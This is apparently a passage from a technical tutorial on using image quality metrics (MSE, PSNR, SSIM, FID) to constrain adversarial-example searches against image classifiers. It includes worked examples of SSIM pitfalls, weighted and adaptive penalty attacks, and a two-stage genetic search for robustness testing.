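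Nilsson and Akenine-Möller (2020), in *Understanding SSIM*, doubt that SSIM has much to do with perception. They cite earlier work in which MSE, computed over the same windows, accounted for at least 93% of the variation in a version of SSIM without the constants. This fits the arithmetic above. For one seed and one kind of distortion, the denominators barely change, so SSIM and MSE will mostly rank images alike. Their rankings differ when the perturbation can move between flat and textured areas or switch from noise to a brightness change, as it can in a search.

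### Where SSIM gives misleading scores

SSIM overreacts in dark areas. Its brightness factor depends on the relative change in the mean, an idea borrowed from Weber's law, which holds that the smallest brightness change a person notices is roughly proportional to the background brightness. Near black, this makes tiny changes look enormous:

| Mean before | Mean after | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 136 | 0.998 |
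| 0 | 2 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 8 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 26 | 0.01 |

Nilsson and Akenine-Möller point out that the step from 0 to 2 is hard to see. They also object that Weber's law describes a spot against its background in one image, whereas SSIM compares two separate images. The problem affects night scenes and MNIST, whose images are mostly black background. An SSIM of 0.9 therefore means something different for a white digit on black than for a daylight photograph, so a threshold chosen on one dataset will not carry over to the other.

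SSIM penalizes noise too little near strong edges. In a window split evenly between pixel values of 40 and 200, the variance is 6,400, so noise with a variance of 64 lowers the score only to 0.995. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller found bands of near-perfect scores along edges that had equally strong noise on both sides. The bands are as wide as the window, so they extend into smooth areas where the noise is easy to see.

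Many programs convert colour images to greyscale before computing SSIM, which discards some colour differences. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes one common conversion, which weights red by 0.213, green by 0.715 and blue by 0.072. Raising red by 7 levels while lowering green by 2 and blue by 1 changes the grey value by only about 0.01. The MSE over the three channels is 18, but greyscale SSIM is practically 1. A search that scores candidates this way can put most of its perturbation into colour with almost no drop in SSIM. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller made pairs of plainly different colours that scored about 0.99, and they advise against using SSIM on colour images.

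Like MSE, SSIM also penalises small movements heavily. Wang and Bovik shifted a portrait slightly to the right, with little visible loss of quality. The shifted portrait had an MSE of 871 and an SSIM of 0.404, both worse than the 309 and 0.576 for an obviously noisy version. They describe a variant, complex wavelet SSIM, that tolerates small shifts and gave the shifted portrait 0.933. A tester who wants to count slight camera movement as a natural change would need a measure of that kind, and would also have to stop restricting perturbations to a small norm ball.

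SSIM can be negative. Huang and colleagues give its range as 0 to 1, but *DSSIM* (2022), which describes a version of the index for scientific data, gives −1 to 1. The score is negative when the covariance is negative enough to outweigh C₂, meaning one window is roughly the reverse of the other. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller added a checkerboard of +6 and −6 to one copy of an image and the opposite checkerboard to another. In a flat area the covariance is −36, so SSIM is (−72 + 58.5) / (36 + 36 + 58.5), or about −0.10, even though they consider the difference almost or entirely invisible.

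Within a norm ball of radius r, the covariance cannot fall below −r²/4. At a radius of 8 levels, twice that bound is −32, and adding 58.5 gives a positive number, so SSIM stays positive. SSIM can become negative above a radius of about 10.8 levels, and Huang and colleagues use a radius of about 25 for MNIST. Some versions of SSIM raise the structure term to a fractional power, as does multi-scale SSIM, which compares the images at several resolutions. A negative number raised to a fractional power has no real value, and most programs return an error code instead of a score. This problem does not arise when all powers are set to 1.

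### Choices that change the score

Two programs can give different scores for the same pair of images. Large errors usually come from using the wrong pixel range, L. If L stays at 255 for images scaled to between 0 and 1, PSNR comes out 48 dB too high. The constants in SSIM also become much larger than the other terms, so a completely black image and a completely white one have an SSIM of 0.87. For images scaled to between −1 and 1, L should be 2. The table shows the scores under different settings for the nearly flat patch with noise from the worked example.

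| Setting | SSIM |
|---|---|
| 8-bit pixels, L = 255 | 0.51 |
| 8-bit pixels, L = 1 by mistake | 0.11 |
| Pixels scaled to 0–1, L = 255 by mistake | 1.00 |
| 8-bit pixels, L = 255, after averaging each 2×2 block | 0.81 |

The averaging cuts the variance of the noise from 64 to 16, and the last row assumes that the patch's own variation is smooth enough for the averaging to preserve it. Venkataramanan and colleagues list two programs that shrink images in this way before computing SSIM if the shorter side is well over 256 pixels, and several that never do. The shrinking can affect high-resolution photographs, but CIFAR-10 images are too small to be shrunk this way.

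Other resizing also affects the scores. *MSIQ* (2026), a paper on judging enlarged images, compared several ways of resizing images to a common size before scoring them, and found that the choice typically changed PSNR by about 5 dB and SSIM by 0.04. It is safer to compare the seed and the altered image at the size the classifier receives.

The number format can also cause errors. In unsigned 8-bit arithmetic, 200 − 208 gives 248 instead of −8. *AudioLift* (2026), a paper on a system for animating portraits, avoids this by converting pixels to floating point before subtracting. Its description of the metrics is a good example to follow because it also states the pixel range, the window, the handling of colour and the order of averaging.

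Wang and colleagues computed SSIM over 11×11-pixel windows, with Gaussian weights that fall off from the centre. *Image Thresholding* (2026) notes that the Python library scikit-image defaults to 7×7 windows with equal weights, while *AllMetrics* (2025) lists 11×11 for TensorFlow and TorchMetrics. An 11×11 window covers 12% of a 32×32 CIFAR-10 image, so the comparison is much less local than on a large photograph. Larger windows also take longer to compute in a straightforward program. For equal weights, Venkataramanan and colleagues avoid this by keeping running totals of the pixel values, so computing time doesn't depend on window size. This is useful when a search has to score thousands of candidates.

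Pixels near the border usually affect SSIM less than pixels in the middle. Scikit-image drops a three-pixel border from the map of local scores before averaging, as *Parametric Gaussian Noise Mixer (PGNM)* (2026) describes. On a CIFAR-10 image this leaves 26×26 = 676 windows. A pixel in the middle belongs to 49 of them and a corner pixel to only one, so a search can change the corners with almost no effect on SSIM.

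Averaging over windows also hides local damage. Suppose one pixel in the middle of a flat grey 32×32 image changes by 54 levels, enough to leave a visible dot. The score falls to about 0.5 in each of the 49 windows that contain the pixel and stays at 1 in the rest, so SSIM for the whole image is still 0.96. PSNR is 43.6 dB. A norm ball of radius 8 excludes this image, so it is worth keeping the limit on single pixels even when the search uses a quality metric.

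For colour images, Hameed and György compute SSIM separately for red, green and blue and average the three scores. Venkataramanan and colleagues report that most programs use only brightness, while two common video tools weight brightness at 0.8 and each of two colour-difference channels at 0.1. Scores from different methods are not comparable.

The order of averaging matters when a tester reports one PSNR for many images. Two images with MSEs of 4 and 124 have an average MSE of 64, which corresponds to a PSNR of 30.1 dB. Their separate PSNRs are 42.1 and 27.2 dB, which average 34.7 dB. Averaging the decibels, as *AudioLift* does, never gives a lower figure than averaging the MSEs first. It also gives infinity if any image in the batch is identical to its seed, which can happen when an attack fails and leaves the seed unchanged.

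### FID, a score for sets of images

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a whole set of altered images with a set of originals. Huang and colleagues list it alongside the other three metrics. A network called Inception-v3, already trained to classify photographs, turns every image into a list of features. FID then compares the averages of the features and how they vary together:

FID = ‖m − m′‖² + Tr(S + S′ − 2(S^½ S′ S^½)^½)

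Here m and m′ are the average feature lists of the two sets, S and S′ are their covariance matrices, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID means the sets are more alike. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the feature has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0 among the originals, and 2.3 and 1.2 among the altered images, FID is 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.13.

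A single image has no covariance, so FID cannot be used to score one candidate during a search. It also does not depend on which altered image came from which seed. If the altered set were the original photographs in a different order, FID would be zero, even though each image might look nothing like the seed paired with it. FID is suited to comparing batches of images from different methods, to the extent that Inception-v3's features are a fair basis for judging them.

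## Writing the metric into the search objective

A quality score affects a search only if it helps decide which images the search keeps. In HDA testing, Huang and colleagues begin with an objective that contains the local distribution itself:

maximise J(x′) + α · p_local(x′), subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ r

J is the prediction loss, and p_local is the probability of the altered image among all the images in the ball of radius r. The weight α sets how much loss the tester will give up for a more probable image.

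Since p_local is unknown, Huang and colleagues put a quality metric M in its place:

maximise J(x′) + α · M(x, x′), subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ r

They tried MSE, PSNR and SSIM as M, as indicators of the local distribution and not as the distribution itself.

### What each metric assumes about nearby images

One can still ask what the local distribution would have to look like for each metric to be the right replacement. The answer given here is an interpretation that goes beyond the HDA paper. It treats the metric as the logarithm of a probability density, since a negative MSE cannot itself be a probability:

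p(x′) ∝ exp(k · M(x, x′))

The constant k sets how fast the probability falls as the score gets worse.

With M = −MSE, this is the density of the seed plus independent Gaussian noise of variance n/(2k) in every pixel value. For a CIFAR-10 image and noise with a standard deviation of 2 levels, k is 384. Under this model, brightening the whole picture by 2 levels is as probable as randomly adding or subtracting 2 levels at each pixel, because both changes have an MSE of 4. A camera could easily produce the uniform brightening but would hardly ever produce the random pattern.

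Nearly every image drawn from the model has an MSE between 3.7 and 4.3, yet the density is highest at the seed, where the MSE is zero. A search that maximises the density therefore favours images much closer to the seed than the noise would typically produce.

With M = PSNR, the density is a power law:

p(x′) ∝ MSE^(−4.34k)

The density grows without limit as the image approaches the seed. Halving every pixel change multiplies the density by the same factor whether the changes shrink from 8 levels to 4 or from 0.2 to 0.1. Under Gaussian noise, the first halving would increase the density by a far larger factor than the second.

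SSIM corresponds to noise whose strength varies across the picture. Faint noise lowers SSIM by roughly var(δ) / (2σ² + C₂), so the implied density is again close to a Gaussian, but with more variance where the window has more contrast. The flat and textured patches used earlier have variances of 4 and 400, which give denominators of 66.5 and 858.5. For the same loss of SSIM, noise in the textured patch can therefore be √(858.5 / 66.5), or about 3.6, times as strong as in the flat patch. In a patch with a mean of 128, an even change in brightness can be about 22 times as strong as the noise in the flat patch.

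All three densities peak at the seed, so the quality term alone always favours leaving the image unchanged.

### Why MSE and PSNR differ as added terms

MSE and PSNR are interchangeable as limits. For 8-bit images, a PSNR of at least 40 dB is equivalent to an MSE of at most 6.5, so the best image under one limit is also the best under the other.

This changes when the metric is added to the loss, because the search then compares a small gain in J with a small change in the metric. The term −MSE always falls by 1 when the MSE rises by 1. The slope of PSNR depends on where the search is:

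d(PSNR) / d(MSE) = −10 / (ln 10 · MSE) ≈ −4.34 / MSE

| MSE | Typical pixel change (root of the MSE) | Slope of −MSE | Slope of PSNR, in dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 levels | −1 | −0.07 |
| 16 | 4 levels | −1 | −0.27 |
| 4 | 2 levels | −1 | −1.09 |
| 1 | 1 level | −1 | −4.34 |
| 0.25 | half a level | −1 | −17.4 |

A PSNR term thus hardly restrains a search that is already far from the seed, but it strongly resists the first small changes.

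Suppose that J starts at −0.45 at the seed and rises by 0.2 for each level of typical pixel change, s, up to about 6 levels. With an MSE term the objective is:

−0.45 + 0.2s − αs²

For α = 0.025, J is highest at s = 4, where it is 0.35 and the image is adversarial. Doubling the weight to α = 0.05 moves the maximum to s = 2, where J is −0.05 and the classifier is still right, so the attack fails.

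With a PSNR term and α = 0.05, the slope of the objective is 0.2 − 0.434/s, so the objective has a minimum at s = 2.17. A search that starts below this point moves back to the seed, and one that starts above it moves outwards for as long as J keeps rising. Changing α moves the minimum but doesn't turn it into a maximum. The two terms can reach a stable balance only where J levels off.

As written, the PSNR objective also scores the unchanged seed above every adversarial example for any positive α, because the seed's PSNR is infinite. A tester can prevent this by capping PSNR or by accepting only images with J above zero. Huang and colleagues use a genetic search that leaves out the metric while most candidates are still correctly classified.

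With that safeguard, MSE and PSNR did not differ significantly on any of the five datasets in their experiments, as measured by the FID between the seeds and the adversarial examples found, where lower is better. SSIM did worse than MSE on all five. On CIFAR-10, the FID was 96.4 when the search used the loss alone, 65.7 with MSE, 67.4 with PSNR and 76.3 with SSIM. SSIM's worse results could reflect a weakness of the metric, but its term may also have counted for less against the loss, because the same α does not give two metrics equal influence on the search.

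### Sign, scale and the choice of α

PSNR and SSIM rise as the image gets closer to its seed, so they enter the objective with a plus sign, while MSE enters with a minus sign. The terms can also differ greatly in scale. If J is a difference between two probabilities, it lies between −1 and 1. In a ball of radius 8, the MSE of an 8-bit image can reach 64, which easily outweighs J when α = 1. If the same image is scaled to between 0 and 1, the MSE cannot exceed 0.001, so the term has almost no effect when α = 1.

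One simple remedy is to divide by the largest value the ball allows:

M = 1 − MSE / r²

This score runs from 0, when every pixel has changed by the full radius, to 1 at the seed. A typical change of 4 levels in a ball of radius 8 scores 0.75, so with α = 1 the search accepts that change only if it raises J by at least 0.25. SSIM already has a convenient scale, but in a small ball its values may all lie between, say, 0.9 and 1, so it may need a larger α to have any effect.

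Khormali, Nyang and Mohaisen (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with an Optimized Quality*, use a weighted sum of four terms, and their results show that a term's weight can be a misleading guide to its influence. The first term is the length of the perturbation. The second compares the number of edges in the two images, the third measures the perturbation after a Fourier transform, which splits it into fine and coarse patterns, and the fourth compares the directions of local edges. The first term has a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.2 each. On CIFAR-10, the four terms averaged 3.2, 3.3, 36.2 and 1.1. If they enter the sum on that scale, the Fourier term supplies 7.24 of a total of 9.40, or 77%, despite its weight of 0.2.

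The Fourier term may also repeat the first term. A Fourier transform preserves the total squared size of a perturbation up to a constant factor, so the formula as written measures the perturbation's length a second time unless some frequencies are left out. The edge term compares only the number of edges, so it would not detect edges that had moved.

The search still improved the scores it optimised. On CIFAR-10, adding the other terms to the first reduced the edge difference from 5.06 to 3.3 and the Fourier term from 56.2 to 36.2, but made the perturbation slightly larger. Khormali and colleagues also asked 70 people to label some of the images. The participants chose the correct label for 94.4% of the CIFAR-10 examples but only 73.6% of the traffic signs, which many of them did not know. This supports the claim that the images kept their true labels, but it does not test whether they looked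 natural.

The scale of the loss also affects its weight relative to the metric. Some searches compute the loss from a network's raw scores, before these are converted to probabilities. Multiplying all the raw scores by ten leaves every prediction the same but gives the loss ten times as much weight relative to the metric.

There is no formula for the best α. Huang and colleagues found that a larger α made perturbations less visible but lowered the prediction loss, which stayed positive, and they used α = 1 in their main comparisons. In an ordinary single-objective genetic search, the share of adversarial examples among the candidates dropped sharply to zero as α increased. It is therefore sensible to try several values on a few seeds and record both the quality score and the share of seeds that yield an adversarial example, because choosing α by quality score alone would lead to a weight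 so large that the search finds no adversarial examples.

### Limits and fixed penalties

A tester who knows the lowest acceptable quality can set it as a hard limit and maximise J among the images that meet it. This is easy for MSE. If a step raises the MSE to 64 and the limit is 16, halving every pixel change gives the nearest image that meets the limit.

SSIM has no comparable formula. Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, state that one cannot strictly clip an image to a given SSIM. Korgialas, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR++*, write their limit as two conditions:

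‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε and SSIM(x, x′) ≥ τ

They enforce the first constraint by clipping pixel values. Because SSIM is nonlinear, they turn the SSIM constraint into a continuous penalty, so their search can pass through images that violate it.

The tester can still enforce a firm SSIM limit with a cruder correction, by shrinking the whole perturbation towards zero until the image meets the limit. This works for any limit below 1 because SSIM is 1 at the seed. However, the result is rarely the nearest acceptable image, and the classifier may label it correctly again.

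An attack can also apply the limit only after the search. Hameed and György ran PGD for 20 steps and, among the images that fooled the classifier, kept the one with the highest SSIM. When they required an SSIM of at least 0.8, this raised the success rate on CIFAR-10 by about 6–11% compared with keeping the last image. The method doesn't need the metric's gradient and adds only 20 SSIM calculations, but it can choose only among the images PGD generates.

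A weighted penalty can steer the search, although in HDA testing it does so only while most of the candidates are adversarial. One weight also rarely suits all seeds. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which the best weight varied by orders of magnitude between images and between models. A seed close to another class needs only a small change, so it can succeed under a weight that would keep a more typical seed below J = 0. The best-known penalty method, the Carlini–Wagner attack, therefore repeats the whole search with different weights for each image.

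### Weights that adjust during the search

Rony and colleagues avoid these repeated searches by letting the weight change as the search proceeds. They also swap the roles of the two terms, so that the distance D becomes the objective and misclassification becomes the constraint:

minimise D(x, x′), subject to d(x′) < 0

For SSIM, D can be 1 − SSIM. The quantity d is the true label's score minus the highest score among the wrong labels, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall. The division cancels any overall rescaling of the network's scores.

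At each step, their algorithm does the following:

1. It computes d for the current image.
2. It raises the weight μ on the constraint if d is positive, meaning the classifier is still right, and lowers μ if d is negative.
3. It moves the image in the direction that reduces the distance plus the weighted penalty, and clips the pixels to the valid range.

With the penalty function and a starting weight of 1, a d of 0.5 gives a new weight of about 2.1, and a d of −0.5 gives about 0.44. Jumps of this size made the search unstable, so the algorithm averages the new weight with the old one. In a search on one MNIST digit, this averaging cut the length of the final perturbation from 2.13 to 1.71. The algorithm also makes the penalty steeper if it has found no adversarial example and d has hardly improved over ten steps.

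On CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack ran each image through the network nearly 8,000 times to reach a median perturbation length of 0.40, equivalent to a PSNR of about 43 dB. The adaptive method matched this with 100 runs per image and reached 0.38 with 1,000. On MNIST, the adaptive method with 1,000 runs succeeded on every image. The fixed-penalty attack succeeded on only 40% of images on average across four networks, mainly because it nearly always failed on one of them.

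The method has two limitations for testing. It needs the network's gradients, which a black-box tester lacks. It also looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier, so J may be barely above zero for the example it finds, whereas Huang and colleagues want examples with a high loss for retraining. A tester could require d to be below a chosen negative value instead of just below zero, but the perturbation would be larger.

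### Searching for a range of trade-offs

A multi-objective search keeps loss and quality separate and returns a set of images. It discards an image only if another is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Suppose three candidates have a J of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3 and an SSIM of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. The search discards the third because the second is better on both measures. It keeps the first two because the first is closer to the seed and the second fools the classifier more strongly. The tester then chooses between them.

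Researchers use the term "multi-objective" loosely. Khormali and colleagues apply it to their weighted sum of four terms, which returns a single compromise. *Adversarial Example Generation using Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization* (Suzuki, Takeshita and Ono, 2020) describes a search that returns a range of compromises. Its basic version minimises both the probability of the true label and the size of the perturbation, using only the classifier's outputs.

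Their algorithm divides the task into many smaller ones, each with a different pair of weights that it sets automatically. For each pair, it computes how far an image is from the best value found so far on each measure, multiplies the two gaps by the weights, and tries to reduce the larger result. Tasks with similar weights share candidates. Because the algorithm tries to reduce the larger weighted gap instead of the sum, it can also find intermediate trade-offs that no weighted sum would select, such as those in the PSNR example above.

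Huang and colleagues considered a search of this kind and decided against it. It needs a very large number of queries to the classifier, many of them for images that look excellent but don't fool it. The unaltered seed is the extreme case, since no image can have a better quality score. Suzuki and colleagues include it among their starting candidates and expect it to survive to the end of the search.

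The objection is strongest when the tester wants only one image per seed. *Attention-Guided Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Large-Scale Multiobjective Evolutionary Optimization* (2021) computes a full range of trade-offs, then keeps only the successful image with the smallest perturbation. The range is more useful for a few important seeds, where a tester wants to see how much image quality drops with each increase in the loss.

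### Splitting SSIM into two constraints

Hameed and György based their search on SSIM, with adjustable weights. SSIM is awkward to use as a constraint because a step between two images that meet an SSIM limit may pass through images that don't. Hameed and György therefore constrained its two factors separately, S₁ for brightness and S₂ for contrast and structure.

Each factor is better behaved than their product. Over most of the relevant range, if two images both meet the limit on S₁, so does any blend of them, and the same holds for S₂. For S₂, this requires that the altered image not reverse the seed's pattern too strongly. The method has four constraints:

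- S₁ ≥ ζ₁
- S₂ ≥ ζ₂
- 2μμ′ + C₁ ≥ 0
- 2 cov + C₂ ≥ 0

The third always holds, because pixel values are never negative. The fourth keeps the image in the range where S₂ behaves well. For CIFAR-10, Hameed and György set ζ₁ and ζ₂ to 0.99, so an image that meets both limits has an SSIM of at least 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98.

The misclassification loss is the true label's score minus the highest wrong score, or zero if that difference is negative, multiplied by a constant c. It reaches zero as soon as the classifier is wrong. The attack adds the four constraints to this loss, each with its own weight, and alternates between two updates. The first changes the image to reduce the total. The second raises the weight of every constraint that the image violates and lowers the other weights, but never below zero. If S₂ is 0.85, for example, it misses the limit by 0.14, and its weight keeps growing,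 which gives the constraint more influence on the image update.

The constant c still has to be set for each image. The search starts at 0.001 and multiplies c by ten until it finds an adversarial example, then repeatedly halves the range. It runs nine rounds of 1,000 steps, which takes far more computation than the method of Rony and colleagues. The problem is also non-convex, so the final image is not guaranteed to meet the constraints.

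On MNIST, Hameed and György attacked a network trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. PGD with the same limit fooled it on 7% of the images, and the SSIM search fooled it on almost 100%. The comparison is weak evidence about SSIM, because only PGD limited the change to each pixel. The elastic net attack, which penalises absolute and squared pixel changes but also has no per-pixel limit, fooled the network on 100%.

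Using SSIM improves the quality of the images. In one version of their search, Hameed and György started from the result of the elastic net attack. The search turned the nearly unrecognisable handwritten 3 described earlier into the readable one, raising the SSIM from 0.39 to 0.58 at almost the same PSNR. It rearranged the changes without noticeably reducing them, which an MSE or PSNR term would not have rewarded.

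Using SSIM helped only at some quality levels. All the successful images from the two SSIM searches scored above 0.5, while some from the elastic net attack scored well below that. But when an SSIM of 0.8 was required, all three methods succeeded on more than 80% of the images. Above that level, the SSIM search that started from the elastic net result did best, and the elastic net attack did slightly better than the SSIM search that started from the seed. The starting point may therefore matter as much to a tester as the metric.

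In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the SSIM search with no minimum SSIM fooled all three networks trained to resist attack on every image. On the network hardest for PGD, 4.5% of the elastic net attack's successful images had an SSIM below 0.7, compared with 0.65% for the SSIM search. When an SSIM of at least 0.9 was required, the SSIM search's success rate was about 20 percentage points higher than the elastic net attack's. Some of the SSIM search's images still scored far below the 0.98 that the two limits imply, so the constraints improved the images but did not always keep them within the limits.

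Hameed and György judged by eye that an SSIM of about 0.7 was enough to keep a CIFAR-10 object recognisable, but they could still see changes in images that scored 0.95 or more. The 0.7 threshold is useful for rejecting images whose true label may have changed. When they raised PGD's radius from 8 to 20 levels, the accuracy of one network fell from 47% to 9%, but some of the altered aeroplanes and deer looked like a frog, a dog or a bird. Part of the drop therefore came from images that were no longer adversarial examples.

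### A recent weighted search

Weighted penalties remain in use. *DASH*, by Nafi and colleagues, combines the results of ten existing attacks, including PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack. Each attack alters the same image, and the method takes a weighted average of the results. It then passes this average to the next stage, where the ten attacks alter it again. The method learns the averaging weights by gradient descent on the following loss:

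minimise 1.3 · (probability of the true label) + 1.0 · (1 − SSIM)

Lowering the probability of the true label by 0.1 therefore improves the objective even if SSIM falls by up to 0.13. Once that probability is near zero, further damage to the image brings little gain.

The table shows results for one CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attack. The third column gives the success rate when JPEG compression, which removes some fine noise, comes before the classifier.

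| Method | Success rate | Success rate after JPEG compression | Average SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 78.4% | 77.3% | 0.869 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 99.8% | 67.7% | 0.954 |
| DASH | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.932 |

The Carlini–Wagner attack, which limits squared pixel changes and does not use SSIM, had the highest SSIM. Like Hameed and György's search, it stops pushing toward misclassification once the classifier is wrong, so its images stay close to the seed but only just cross the decision boundary. DASH keeps lowering the probability of the true label after the classifier is wrong, which lowers SSIM somewhat but produces errors that survive compression. A tester who wants failures that persist when an image is stored or transmitted may accept the lower SSIM.

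The weights in the loss do not guarantee a particular image quality. On a CIFAR-100 network, DASH's average SSIM fell from 0.985 with one stage to 0.946 with two and 0.929 with five, although the success rate without compression was already 100% with two. DASH relies on perceptual scores instead of an overall norm ball, so a tester who adopts its loss would also need to limit pixel changes so that the true label still applies.

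## Running a two-stage genetic search

HDA testing first selects seeds from common kinds of pictures that the classifier handles poorly. It then searches the norm ball around each seed with a genetic algorithm, which needs only black-box access to the classifier. The algorithm keeps a population of candidate images and repeatedly selects the better ones, mixes them and makes small random changes.

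### Choosing the seeds

The ranking of seeds combines the feature density introduced earlier with how easily the classifier fails near each seed. Measuring this fragility directly would use up the budget for the search, so Huang and colleagues predict it and offer two indicators for doing so.

With white-box access, the indicator is the largest entry in the gradient of the prediction loss at the seed, and a larger value suggests a more fragile seed. With black-box access, the tester compares the classifier's outputs for the seed with its outputs for images that have other labels, and takes the smallest distance:

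separation = min ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖∞ over all images x̂ with a different label from x

Here f is the classifier's list of scores. Suppose a cat picture scores 0.55 for "cat", 0.40 for "dog" and 0.05 for "truck", and the closest dog picture scores 0.42, 0.53 and 0.05. The separation is only 0.13, so the cat picture is probably fragile.

To test the indicators, Huang and colleagues estimated local robustness around 1,000 random test images from each dataset. The strength of the correlation with robustness ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 for the separation and from 0.60 to 0.75 for the gradient. On CIFAR-10, the separation had a correlation of 0.67, so it explains about 45% of the variation in robustness. This is good enough for ranking seeds, though the ranking will miss some fragile ones.

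A small separation means high fragility, so the tester first inverts the separation to get a fragility score. The tester then scales density and fragility to the same range, multiplies them and keeps the highest-scoring images as seeds. An image with a density of 0.6 and a fragility of 0.7 scores 0.42, ahead of a more typical image with 0.9 and 0.3 (0.27) and a very fragile but unusual one with 0.1 and 0.95 (about 0.10). If the number of test images is fixed, the tester allocates more of them to seeds with a higher density.

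On CIFAR-10, the selected seeds had about 12 times the density of random ones, as expected, since density was part of the ranking. The difference in fragility is more informative. If the results use natural logarithms, the classifier failed on roughly 8% of the ball around a typical selected seed and about a millionth of the ball around a random one. The ranking favours the most common kinds of picture, so a tester who also cares about rare ones should reserve some seeds for them.

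### The algorithm step by step

The search uses two fitness functions, which are the scores that decide which candidates become parents:

F₁ = J(x′)

F₂ = J(x′) + α · M(x, x′)

F₁ is the prediction loss alone. F₂ is the objective from the previous section, with the quality metric M added. For a population of N candidates and a ball of radius r, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Make N copies of the seed and add a random amount between −r and +r to every pixel value.
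2. Compute F₁ and F₂ for every candidate.
3. If F₁ is negative for most candidates, select parents by F₁. Otherwise, select them by F₂.
4. Pair the parents and swap a random half of their pixel values to make children (crossover).
5. Change a few of the children's pixel values at random, keeping them inside the ball (mutation).
6. Combine the children with their parents to form the next generation, and return to step 2.
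7. Stop after T iterations, or earlier if the best F₂ has stopped improving, and return the m candidates with the highest F₂.

The paper's pseudocode joins the stopping conditions with "or" in a "while" loop, so the loop would run until the search had both converged and reached the iteration limit. In the paper's text, the search stops at whichever comes first. The last step of the pseudocode also ranks candidates by F₂ without checking that J is positive. An image that the classifier labels correctly can have a high F₂ because it is close to the seed, so the tester should discard such images before choosing the final m.

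### One generation with five candidates

This example uses an invented image with only four pixel values, a radius of 8 levels and α = 1. The quality score is the rescaled MSE from the previous section, M = 1 − MSE / 64. In each of the five candidates, every pixel value has moved up or down by the same amount.

| Candidate | Change per pixel | J (= F₁) | MSE | M | F₂ | Chance of selection by F₂ |
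|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | +0.30 | 36 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 19.4% |
| B | 4 | +0.10 | 16 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 22.4% |
| C | 5 | +0.05 | 25 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 17.4% |
| D | 2 | −0.05 | 4 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 23.4% |
| E | 3 | −0.20 | 9 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 17.4% |

A, B and C fool the classifier and are the majority, so the algorithm selects parents by F₂. Each candidate's chance of being selected is its F₂ divided by the total, 3.79. D has the highest chance even though the classifier labels it correctly.

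Suppose the algorithm picks B and D. B's four changes are +4, −4, +4 and −4, and D's are +2, +2, −2 and −2. Swapping the second and fourth values gives one child with +4, +2, +4 and −2 and another with +2, −4, −2 and −4. Both children have an MSE of 10, the average of their parents' 16 and 4. Crossover always preserves the pair's average MSE, because it only moves changes from one image to the other. The population's average MSE therefore falls only through selection and mutations that happen to lower it. Crossover also cannot take an image out of the ball, since every value comes from a parent already inside it.

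Mutation then changes the first child's +4 to +1, which lowers its MSE to 6.25 and raises M to 0.90. If the first child's J is +0.06, its F₂ is 0.96, higher than any candidate's in the table. If the second child has a J of −0.10, the classifier labels it correctly, and its F₂ is 0.74.

If the next generation consisted of B, D and these two children, two of its four images would be adversarial examples. Correctly labelled images would not be the majority, so the algorithm would still use F₂. With one more image like D, they would be the majority, and the algorithm would go back to selecting by F₁ until at least half the images were adversarial again.

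### Selection when scores are negative

Huang and colleagues select parents in proportion to fitness:

pᵢ = Fᵢ / ΣF

This formula works in the example because every F₂ is positive. It fails for F₁, which is negative for most candidates whenever the algorithm uses it. The J values in the table add up to 0.20, so the formula would give A a probability of 150% and E a probability of −100%.

If all the scores are negative, the error is harder to notice because the probabilities still look valid. For example, two candidates with a J of −0.6 and −0.2 receive probabilities of 75% and 25%, which favour the candidate that is further from fooling the classifier.

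The usual remedy is to shift all the scores until none is negative, but the size of the shift affects the search. *Hybrid Evolutionary Computation for Continuous Optimization* (2013) gives the example of two candidates with fitnesses of 2 and 4. The better one is twice as likely to become a parent, but adding 1 to both scores makes it only 1.67 times as likely. The table shows the effect of two shifts on F₁ for the five candidates.

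| Candidate | J | Chance after subtracting the lowest score | Chance after adding 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.30 | 41.7% | 25.0% |
| B | +0.10 | 25.0% | 21.2% |
| C | +0.05 | 20.8% | 20.2% |
| D | −0.05 | 12.5% | 18.3% |
| E | −0.20 | 0% | 15.4% |

Adding 1 to each score makes selection almost random. Subtracting the lowest score favours the best candidates much more strongly, but rules out the worst one. A tester can avoid both problems by selecting on rank, which depends only on the order of the scores.

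Weak selection matters most when the algorithm first switches to F₂. With a radius of 8, random noise on a CIFAR-10 image has an average MSE of 21.3. Because the noise covers 3,072 pixel values, a candidate's MSE typically differs from that average by only about 0.3, so nearly all the starting candidates have an M of about 0.67. Without a suitable shift, the quality metric barely separates them, and the search will need many generations to reduce the perturbation.

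### Why a single combined fitness fails

With a large enough α, a simpler search that used F₂ from start to finish would fill the population with images that are nearly identical to the seed and do not fool the classifier. Among the five candidates, D is correctly labelled and B is adversarial, but D has the higher F₂ once α exceeds 0.8. The unaltered seed has an M of 1. If its J is −0.45, it has a higher F₂ than A, B and C for any α above 2.2.

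This explains the collapse in the share of adversarial examples described in the previous section. In the same experiment, with SSIM as the metric, Huang and colleagues found that the two-stage version kept the share near 0.6 even at large values of α. Large values were needed to raise SSIM enough that the changes were hard to see, and at those values the single-fitness search had no adversarial examples left.

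The 0.6 figure probably comes from the switching rule. Whenever correctly labelled images become the majority, the algorithm ignores quality and selects for loss, which raises the share of misclassified images back above half. A large α then lowers it again. A tester who wanted a larger share could switch at, say, 80% instead of half, but would have fewer generations to improve quality.

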